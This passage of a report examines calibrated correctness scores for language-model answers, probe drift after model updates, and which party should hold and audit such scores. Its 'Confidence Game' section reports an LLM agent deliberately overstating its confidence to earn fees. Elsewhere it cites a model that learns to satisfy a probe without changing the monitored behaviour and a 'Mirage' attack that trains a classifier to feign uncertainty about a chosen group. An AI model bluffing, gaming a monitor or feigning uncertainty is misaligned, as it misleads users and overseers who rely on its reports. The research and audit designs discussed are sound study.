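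As with training a probe, the number of errors in the sample matters as much as its size. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) recalibrated token-probability scores for mathematics answers from five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Fifty labels helped a lot, and hard datasets needed fewer labels than easy ones. Llama-3.1-8B gets 82% of one set of grade-school problems right and 35% of a harder version, so 50 randomly sampled answers would include about 9 errors on the first set and 32 on the second. Ma and colleagues suggest sampling more of the wrong answers. An operator who does this has to reweight the sample to match the true error rate, or the probabilities will all be too low.

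### What recalibration cannot repair

In the running example, changing 0.9 to 0.75 lowered the Brier score from 0.222 to 0.2085 but left AUROC at 0.58. A function that always rises with the score keeps the answers in the same order, so recalibrating with such a function can't improve a poor ranking.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, applied Platt scaling to a linear probe's scores and to the stated confidence of Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. They trained the probe on the model's last hidden state, almost entirely with questions about a supplied passage. Its scores were too low, partly because the training had given correct answers less weight. Platt scaling cut the probe's ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 and its Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09, while its AUROC stayed at 0.88. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC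 of only 0.57, and its Brier score after scaling was 0.15, barely better than the 0.16 from predicting the average accuracy for every answer.

Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, split the Brier score into parts that make the limit explicit. If $\tau$ is the recalibration function and $q(s)$ is the true accuracy among answers scored $s$, then

$$\text{Brier} = N + I + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\tau(s) - q(s))^2\bigr].$$

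$N$ is noise that no predictor could remove, and $I$ is information about correctness that the question and answer contain but the score doesn't. Recalibration affects only the last term. In their example, a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, 80% are right, and every wrong answer comes from confusing minutes with hours. Changing 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16 and brings ECE to zero. The remaining 0.16 is all $I$, since a predictor that detected this error would make no mistakes.

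A single calibration function can also fail when different kinds of question need opposite corrections. In Khan and Misri's test, Laya's confidence was 22 percentage points too high on questions with twelve options and 5 points too low on those with three to five. These errors partly cancelled, so the overall ECE looked acceptable at 0.073. Using one temperature for all the questions raised ECE to 0.173, while using a separate temperature for each type lowered it to 0.039.

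### Repairing a judge on a new subject

Recalibration is most useful when a judge still ranks answers well on a new subject but its probabilities are no longer accurate. Xiao and colleagues tested a generalized judge, trained on MMLU, on TriviaQA. Its AUROC was 0.896, about the same as the 0.895 of a judge trained on TriviaQA, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023. After they fitted a spline on 5% of the new dataset, its ECE fell to 0.031. The judge trained on TriviaQA needed about 10,000 graded answers to reach its slightly lower ECE, around fourteen times as many as the spline needed.

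Both datasets test general knowledge, and the judge's ranking of answers needed no correction. On a task where AUROC is close to 0.5, calibrating with the same 5% of labels would produce probabilities that are accurate on average but nearly the same for every answer.

The labels should also come from the model and the kind of problem that the function will be used on. Ma and colleagues fitted functions on one model or dataset and applied them to another. A function fitted on easy problems improved calibration on hard ones, since the scores were too high on both. But an isotonic fit on Llama's answers to hard problems raised its ECE on easy ones by 0.19 compared with the raw scores, and a fit on Qwen3-4B's answers to the easy problems raised Llama's ECE on the same problems by 0.46.

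### When to answer

A probability becomes a decision once the operator knows what the mistakes cost. Let a wrong answer cost $C_{\text{error}}$, let abstaining cost $C_{\text{abstain}}$ (for example, a reviewer's time), and let a right answer cost nothing. Answering costs $(1-p)\,C_{\text{error}}$ on average. This is less than the cost of abstaining when

$$p > 1 - \frac{C_{\text{abstain}}}{C_{\text{error}}}.$$

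With costs of 1 and 10, the threshold is 0.9. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) gets the same threshold from rewards of 1 for a correct action, 0 for doing nothing and −9 for a wrong action. This is the same problem with 1 point added to every outcome.

Under this rule, the penalty for abstaining is fixed. If abstaining means passing the question to a person who is wrong 5% of the time, that person's errors add 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to the penalty, and the threshold drops to 0.85.

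The rule also needs $p$ to be accurate near the threshold. When $p$ is 0.9, an operator expects a loss of 1 from either answering or abstaining. If only 70% of such answers are correct, and each wrong answer has a loss of 10, the average loss from answering is 0.3 × 10 = 3. Over 100 questions, the operator should then expect a total loss of 300 instead of 100.

An inaccurate probability does no harm if it falls on the same side of the threshold as the accurate one. In the running example, suppose the penalty for an error is 3, which puts the threshold at 0.67. The raw scores of 0.9 and 0.6 then lead to the same decisions as the recalibrated 0.75 and 0.6. The system answers 60 questions, gets 15 wrong and passes on 40, for a total penalty of 85, compared with 93 for answering everything and 100 for answering nothing. If the penalty for an error is 5, the threshold is 0.8. With the raw scores,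 the system still answers the 60 questions, and the total is 115. Both recalibrated scores are below the threshold, so the system answers nothing and the total is 100. Recalibration reduces the total by 15, but using the predictor is now no better than answering nothing, because it never identifies a group of answers that is reliable enough.

Subramani and colleagues found the same thing when Llama-3.2-3B had to choose software commands for simulated requests. With a penalty of 9 for a wrong command, acting on the model's raw token probabilities lost 1.528 points per request. Recalibrating the probabilities raised the score to 0.000, the same score a system gets by never acting.

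### Answering only the safer questions

Operators often can't quantify the harm an error does, so they set a maximum error rate instead. They then choose the lowest threshold at which the accepted answers meet it. Xiao and colleagues did this for Llama3-70B's answers to MMLU. With an error rate of 5% among the accepted answers, they could accept 30.0 percentage points more of the answers using the generalized judge than using the model's own P(True) scores, which are an unusually weak baseline. With a judge trained only on Llama3-70B's graded answers, they could accept 10.8 points fewer than with the generalized one, so about two-thirds of the gain came from training on graded answers at all.

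Alves and Vermeersch measured coverage at 95% accuracy for several scores. The "new" column covers six question-answering datasets absent from the predictors' training data. For this column, they chose each score's threshold again using its results on those datasets.

| Score for Gemma-2-2B's answers | AUROC, familiar | Coverage, familiar | Coverage, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.88 | 62.1% | 20.7% |
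| Random forest on the text | 0.80 | 22.7% | 0.3% |
| Token probabilities | 0.80 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0% | 0% |

A difference of 0.08 in AUROC led to a difference of about 40 points or more in coverage, because coverage at a strict accuracy target depends on how few errors are among the highest scores. The probe also made human review more efficient, since 43% of the answers it sent to review were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers.

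On the new datasets, the model's accuracy fell from 81% to 65%, so any score would have had to reject more answers to keep the accepted ones as accurate. With the threshold kept at 0.5, the accuracy of accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%, which an operator would not have noticed at first. Even on familiar questions, a threshold can overfit the sample used to choose it. Alves and Vermeersch chose a threshold for a linear text predictor to give 97% accuracy, but accuracy on held-out answers was 94.2%, so the error rate was nearly twice what they intended.

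A target for average accuracy can accept answers that a cost rule would reject. If 80 answers each have a 0.99 probability of being correct and another 20 each have a probability of 0.79, accepting all 100 meets a 95% target. But if an error costs 20 times as much as a review, a person should review the 20 less reliable answers.

Results on these benchmarks may not predict the savings in real use. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty. Of the 22 benchmarks that at least two of the reviewed papers used, only two had questions that people find hard and would plausibly ask a model. None involved decisions with serious consequences.

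### When the user disagrees

A calibrated probability can also be combined with other evidence, such as a user's objection. Suppose the predictor gives an answer $p = 0.8$, and past records show that users dispute 10% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability after an objection is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.08}{0.18} \approx 0.44.$$

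If the user reads the answer and doesn't object, the probability that it is correct rises to about 0.88. A system with a threshold of 0.67 would show the answer at first and send it for review if the user objected.

The calculation assumes that objections are unrelated to the predictor's score within the group of right answers and within the group of wrong ones. This fails if something like hesitant wording affects both. The calculation would then count the wording twice, and 0.44 would be too low. The 50% is also an average over all wrong answers, and users will seldom dispute an answer that repeats a common misconception they hold.

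### After the model changes

Even an update to the same target model changes the hidden states that a probe reads. Most of the evidence comes from probes that detect harmful requests or private data, not wrong answers. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, kept such probes fixed while changing two open models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered most of the loss, so most of the information was still in the hidden states but represented differently. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difference, with losses of 0.08 to 0.10 after fine-tuning one model and little loss after quantisation.

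Other probes have kept working after larger changes to the model. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, took probes that detect unsafe requests in four base models and applied them to the models' chat and reasoning versions. AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the main test set. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) found that a correctness probe from an early stage of a model's training still had an AUROC of about 0.75 at the end of training. An operator can't tell in advance whether a probe will still work after fine-tuning, so it needs to be tested again on the fine-tuned model.

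That test has to include the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the thresholds of probes that detect harmful requests so that they flagged 1% of harmless ones, then replaced the model with a later public version. The false-alarm rate at least doubled or halved in 11 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1% to 15%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 11. An update that shifts every score by the same amount produces this pattern, because it changes how many requests cross the threshold but not how they are ranked.

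The operator can run stored, graded answers through the new weights to check whether the probe still ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. The old grades remain valid because the text hasn't changed. But the old model wrote those answers, so the operator needs to grade new ones to learn how often the new model is right at a given score. This is true even for a judge that reads only text. If the new model is more accurate, the old probabilities will be too low and people will review more answers than necessary. If users respond to a better model by asking harder questions, the probabilities may end up too high.

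Labels can also become outdated even when the model doesn't change. An answer naming a company's chief executive may be right in January and wrong in June. Khan and Misri cite a triage model whose ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.40 as conditions changed over time.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that a model trained against a fixed probe can learn to satisfy it without changing the behaviour the probe was meant to detect. A developer who has used a correctness score as a reward therefore needs newly graded answers before relying on that score as a check.

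### Running costs and signs of failure

Scoring with a probe takes almost no extra compute, because the target model has already computed the hidden states. Alves and Vermeersch's probe has 2,305 parameters. Xiao and colleagues' fine-tuned judge would need about three and a half hours to score 100,000 answers, and their prompted judge would need three days. P(True) requires the target model to read the question and answer again, but Ma and colleagues cut the extra tokens by 88% by adding the True-or-False question directly after the original answer. Recalibrating the score takes a single line of arithmetic.

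Grading is the larger recurring expense, and it is easy to spend it on the wrong answers. When a system withholds low-scoring answers and reviewers see only those, their corrections contain no information about errors among the high-scoring ones. Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people also check a share of the high-scoring answers, to detect drift and to supply data for retraining.

The larger this sample is, the smaller the drop in accuracy it can detect. If 95% of accepted answers are meant to be right, a random check of 200 has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so it would probably detect a fall to 88% but not one to 94%. ECE is even less reliable in small samples. Khan and Misri simulated perfectly calibrated scores and found that ECE could still reach 0.20 by chance with 25 items, but only about 0.05 with 681.

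Even without graded answers, a sharp change in the share of answers above the threshold can be a warning. If it follows an update and the questions are the same, the scores have probably shifted. The target model may instead have improved, and telling the two apart requires graded answers. Problems can also occur while the share stays steady, since the model could start making a new kind of mistake that the predictor scores highly. When a check finds errors among the high scores, it is useful to record their subjects. If the errors cluster around one kind of question, such as those where the model confuses minutes with hours, those questions need a better predictor or a separate rule. Recalibrating again would only lower the estimated probability for every answer with the same raw score.

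## Who should build, hold and check the predictor

In nearly all the experiments so far, one research team had both the model's weights and a set of graded answers, and had no product to sell. In commercial use, the developer of a closed model has the weights, while the organisation deploying it finds out which answers were wrong. Neither is a neutral judge of the scores. The experiments didn't test which institution should produce the scores, so the comparison below of who should hold the predictor is mostly argument. There is some direct evidence on two ways a provider could distort a score.

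The table compares four possible holders. The entries are judgements about typical arrangements, and a contract can change several of them.

| | Developer | Deployer | Independent body | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of a closed model | Yes | No | Only by agreement | No |
| Graded cases from real use | Few | Most | Only those it collects | Their own |
| Main incentive | More use, less liability | Fewer costly errors, less time spent on review | Its reputation, and its next contract | A right answer |
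| Notice of model changes | Full | Depends on the contract | Depends on the agreement | Usually little |
| Privacy | Needs customers' data to get labels | Can keep data in-house | Needs copies or invented cases | Shares nothing extra |
| Liability for a wrong answer | Often limited by contract | Usually the most direct | Limited to its own report | Bears the consequences, or is liable as a professional |

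### The case for the developer

Only the developer can put a probe on a closed model. The developer also decides whether customers can get token probabilities. In 2025, OpenAI's and Google's APIs could return them for some models, Anthropic's could not, and none of the three offered hidden states. Access also differs between models from the same company, so a deployer should check it again before switching models.

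Google has shown that a developer can run probes at scale. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini. The best probe performed about as well as a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The researchers also combined the two, using the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sending the 8% or so of requests in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. A correctness predictor could use the same design, with a judge model checking only the answers that get middling scores.

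But these probes judge whether a request is harmful, which a developer can label from the request itself. To label an answer about a hospital's own dosing rules, the developer would need those rules. Full access to the model didn't prevent problems with unfamiliar inputs either. Probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the researchers redesigned the probes.

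The developer also knows in advance about updates that could make a probe unreliable, so it can refit the probe and release it with the update. A customer may learn about an update only when errors increase.

The developer can provide a score more cheaply and quickly than anyone else. A customer could probably do without the developer's score, though, because access to a model's own hidden states seems to give only a small advantage in predicting whether its answers are correct.

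### When the provider profits from high confidence

The main argument against the developer is that it earns money when people use its model. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study this problem with a model from game theory. An AI agent earns a fee $c$ whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. The user can also do the task herself, which costs her more effort, $e$, but always works. A completed task is worth $r$ to her. If the agent's chance of success is $p$, she should delegate when

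$$rp - c > r - e, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{e-c}{r}.$$

With $r = 10$, $e = 4$ and $c = 1$, the threshold is 0.7.

The agent knows whether its chance of success on a task is high or low, and reports one or the other. Some agents are honest, while the rest report whatever earns them the most, and the user can't tell which kind she has. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 0.9 chance of success, and half are hard, with a 0.3 chance. If 60% of agents are honest and the others always report high confidence, 100 tasks produce 70 high reports, 50 on easy tasks and 20 on hard ones. About 73% of these tasks would succeed, which is enough for the user to delegate them. If only 40% of agents are honest, there are 80 high reports and 67.5% of those tasks would succeed, which is too low. The user then does everything herself, including the easy tasks that the agent would probably have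 done well.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by every agent isn't an equilibrium of their two-round game. If the user expects honesty, she attributes a failure after a high report to bad luck, so an agent can bluff without harming its reputation. If she is more suspicious, a failure may cost the agent its next fee. On a task with success probability $p$, a bluff then gains one fee now and loses one later with probability $1-p$. With weight $\delta$ on the present and $1-\delta$ on the future, the agent bluffs on every hard task when

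$$\delta > (1-\delta)(1-p).$$

For $p = 0.3$, that means any $\delta$ above about 0.41. A more patient agent still bluffs on some hard tasks. An agent whose reputation is good enough to survive a failure bluffs on every hard task, however patient it is.

The researchers then gave a language model the agent's role and told it the true chance of success on each task. Across 100 combinations of reputation and patience, it reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones. It had been given the probabilities, so it can't have overstated its chances out of ignorance. It overstated them less than the theory predicts, apparently because it underestimated the user's trust. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model estimated the chance of delegation at 0.68 on average.

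In a second experiment, the model judged its own chances of being correct on multiple-choice mathematics questions. The table compares the confidence it gave when asked directly with the confidence it gave in the game.

| | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence on right answers minus that on wrong ones | 0.285 | 0.139 |
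| Accuracy of answers with confidence of 0.90 or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The game doubled the model's overconfidence and halved the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. The second effect is worse for a customer, because recalibration can correct overconfidence but not a poor ranking.

Arghal and colleagues estimated how much bluffing harms a user by applying the bluffing rates from the first experiment to their theoretical model. A user who took the reports at face value lost 68% of what she would have gained from an honest agent. Knowing exactly how often the agent bluffed would have recovered only 29% of that loss. The other 71% was due to information that the reports no longer contained.

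This is good evidence that an incentive can distort a language model's stated confidence even when the model has the right number, but it isn't evidence that this happens in commercial products. The experiments tested one model in a game that rewarded it for being used, with a formula standing in for the user. A real developer also has a reputation among thousands of customers, who can compare their experiences.

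A probe would replace the model's own report of its confidence, but the developer would still choose the probe's training data, how to recalibrate it and which test results to publish. The developer would also still have an incentive to overstate the model's reliability.

A customer could try to remove the incentive to inflate scores by charging the developer for inaccurate ones. With a penalty of $k$ times the squared error, reporting $q$ when the true probability is $p$ costs the developer an extra $k(q-p)^2$ on average. Suppose the developer earns a fee of 1 only if the score reaches the customer's threshold of 0.9. For an answer with a true probability of 0.6, the developer profits from overstating unless $k$ is above $1/0.3^2$, or about 11. At 0.85, $k$ would have to be above 400. The customer would also have to grade the answers it withheld. Paying the same fee whether or not the answer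 passes the threshold is simpler and removes this reason to inflate the score. The developer would still want its model to look reliable when the contract comes up for renewal.

### Feigned uncertainty

A provider can also benefit from scores that are too low. A lender that wants to avoid certain applicants could call their cases "uncertain" and send them through a long review, which attracts less attention than rejecting them. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, built an attack called Mirage that trains a classifier to do this. Outside a chosen group of inputs, training is normal. Inside the group, it pushes the classifier's probabilities towards

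$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C} \ \text{ for the right class}, \qquad \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C} \ \text{ for each of the others},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that keeps the right class ahead.

In one of their tests, a classifier predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan. The attack targeted applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan, about 2% of the data. With two classes and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the target probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, so the classifier still predicts the right outcome but with only about 60% confidence. Its accuracy on the group was 93.6% before the attack and 93.7% after it, so an audit of accuracy would not have detected the attack.

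An audit of calibration can detect the attack, because the classifier is right far more often in this group than its confidence implies. But the audit has to cover more than the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The attack raised that average, the overall ECE, from 0.009 to only 0.029, which would be a good result for most of the predictors in earlier sections. In the band of confidence scores that the attack targeted, the gap was 0.11.

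Rabanser and colleagues designed a check of each confidence band that lets an auditor learn only whether a provider's model passes, without seeing the model. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The provider first commits to its model's weights, so it can't switch to a different model during the test. It then runs the model on the auditor's reference cases and proves that each output came from the committed weights. Finally, it sorts the cases into confidence bands and proves that the gap between confidence and accuracy in every band is below a public limit.

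The time required rises steeply with the size of the model. The loan classifier took 0.42 seconds per case. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, the estimate was 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per image, so 1,000 images would take nearly four days. Although these figures are from a laptop, language models have billions of parameters, so the method is probably impractical for them at present. A probe is small enough to check quickly, but the provider would also have to prove that the hidden states came from the right language model, which would take far more computation.

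The check also can't detect feigned uncertainty about a group that the reference cases leave out. A failed test doesn't prove dishonesty, because models can be badly calibrated for innocent reasons. The experiments covered only classifiers for images and tabular data, where the right label is known. With free-form answers, the proof could show that the provider did the arithmetic correctly, but not that the answers were graded correctly.

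### The case for the deployer

The deployer sees the questions people ask and often learns which answers were wrong. For example, a hospital's pharmacists correct dosing advice, and a law firm's associates discover that a case doesn't support the point it was cited for. Recalibrating the predictor on a few hundred of the deployer's own labeled answers can correct many errors in its probabilities. The deployer also knows how serious a mistake would be, so it is well placed to choose the threshold. If the deployer uses an open model as the judge, it can keep all its records on its own computers.

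However, a small clinic may grade too few answers to learn which subjects are risky, and may have nobody who can maintain a predictor.

The deployer's incentives aren't always good either. A deployer under pressure to spend less time on review may set a lenient threshold or grade answers generously. The lender in the Mirage example is also a deployer, and its scores harm the applicants rather than the lender.

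### The case for an independent body

An independent body can test every model on the same unpublished cases and compare the results. Developers' own figures can rarely be compared this way. The body also has less reason to favour a high score if it earns nothing from sales of the models.

One main objection is that a developer that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one, or limit the test to subjects where the model does well. The other is that even when the test is honestly run, its results may have little relevance to a particular hospital, whose questions may differ from the auditor's. Unpublished cases also become less useful over time, because the developer receives them when the auditor runs the test.

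Recent commitments in the United States don't solve these problems. In September 2026, six AI companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's company) signed a voluntary accord with the White House that includes outside audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the auditor must assess whether internal controls on the models' capabilities and alignment are effective. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that access technical systems in unintended ways. The article doesn't mention the accuracy of ordinary answers or the calibration of confidence scores, so an auditor could apparently meet the accord's requirements without testing either.

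The companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. But there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The standards could still include calibration, although the announced commitments don't require it.

The accord also doesn't define who can act as an auditor, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO*. She points out that a firm might review controls it helped design, or agree to a test so narrow that customers mistake a limited finding for a general endorsement. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the gaps she describes would also affect an audit of correctness scores.

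### Legal duties in the European Union

Three articles of the EU's AI Act concern the accuracy of "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and the provider must give that level, and the metrics used, in the instructions. Article 13 requires the instructions to explain the system's limitations, including known circumstances that can affect its accuracy. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months.

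None of the three duties requires a probability for each answer. A provider could probably comply by stating a single accuracy figure and the conditions where it holds. But the duties would help anyone building a predictor, because the logs preserve the answers that need grading and the instructions include an accuracy figure to compare the grades with.

The duties also don't cover every sensitive use. Software that counts as a medical device is often high-risk. The Act's list includes legal search tools that courts use to research the facts or the law, but probably not a law firm's own search tool. The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026 to the uses on its list, and from August 2027 to regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so they may not protect a hospital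 yet.

### What a user can do alone

A user without a predictor can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications* tested this with Gemini 3 Flash, Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast. It asked how many hours of play a sports league had in one season, five times for each of eight leagues, then repeated the whole test. The models' stated confidence did not predict their accuracy, and one answer from Gemini 3 Flash was almost 30% off with a stated confidence of 90%. Agreement between the five answers was a much better predictor, explaining 94% of the variation in average accuracy ($R^2 = 0.94$).

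The method fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, which happened with some of the least-known leagues. The procedure therefore starts with a simple question on the same topic, with web search turned off. If the model can't answer it, the user shouldn't trust the model on that topic. The user also has to turn off the model's memory of earlier chats, because that memory made the repeated answers look more consistent than they were.

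The test used one kind of question, and most of the answers were nearly right, so a few bad ones probably account for much of the correlation. Repetition also costs five times as much and takes time that a doctor on a ward may not have. It is more useful for occasional important questions than for routine checks.

### Dividing the work

No single party has everything needed, so the work can be divided. The developer supplies a score with each answer, the deployer recalibrates the score and sets the threshold, and an auditor tests the result on hidden cases. The evidence supports parts of this arrangement, such as recalibrating on local labels and testing again after an update. The division itself rests on argument, which a hypothetical hospital example can help to test.

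The hospital's doctors ask a closed model about drug doses. The developer returns each answer with a score and the model's version number. Pharmacists grade a random sample and find that 160 of the 200 answers with scores of about 0.9 are right. The developer may still have been honest, since its own tests would include few questions about this hospital's rules. If the hospital's threshold is 0.9, these answers would pass with the developer's score. Recalibrating their scores to 0.8 sends them to a pharmacist instead.

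Suppose 30 of the 200 answers were about children, and only 18 of those (60%) were right, compared with 84% of the other 170. A single recalibration curve gives both groups a probability of 0.8. The hospital may not notice the difference, because the margin of error with 30 answers is about 18 percentage points. An auditor who collects 300 such cases from several hospitals can reduce it to about 6 points. The auditor would also be more likely to discover that a provider was feigning uncertainty about one group of patients. The auditor should report results by subject and measure ranking as well as calibration.

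Model updates would be the hardest part of this arrangement to handle. If the pharmacists grade 40 answers a week, they need five weeks to grade 200 answers from a new version. With only two weeks' notice, the hospital would have to use an outdated curve or send far more answers to pharmacists. The contract should therefore require the developer to keep the old version available until the hospital has tested the new one. The developer may object to running two versions, particularly if the update fixes a security problem.

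The hidden cases need protection too. The auditor can write them about fictional patients, which avoids exposing medical records. Submitting them through an ordinary hospital account and replacing them regularly makes it harder for the developer to recognise a test.

The developer, hospital and auditor may also blame one another after an error. The developer can argue that its score was never a guarantee, the hospital can argue that it relied on the score, and the auditor can argue that the case was outside its test. A contract can reduce these disputes by making the developer responsible for giving notice of changes, the hospital for its threshold, and the auditor for the accuracy of its report. It can't settle how a court would rule if a patient were injured.

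If the developer refuses to supply a score, the hospital can train a judge model that reads the question and answer, and the other two roles stay the same. The judge would probably rank answers nearly as well, but it would cost more to run.

The arrangement suits a small law firm less well. Software can catch some legal search errors without a predictor, by looking up whether a cited case exists. It is harder to check whether the case supports the argument, and a firm with a few lawyers won't grade enough answers to recalibrate a score. Confidentiality may also prevent it from sharing clients' questions with other firms. The company that sells the search tool could recalibrate the score instead, using public judgments and questions written by lawyers it pays. But that company profits when lawyers trust its answers, so an outside test would matter more for the law firm than for the hospital,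 which can check the score against its own labels.
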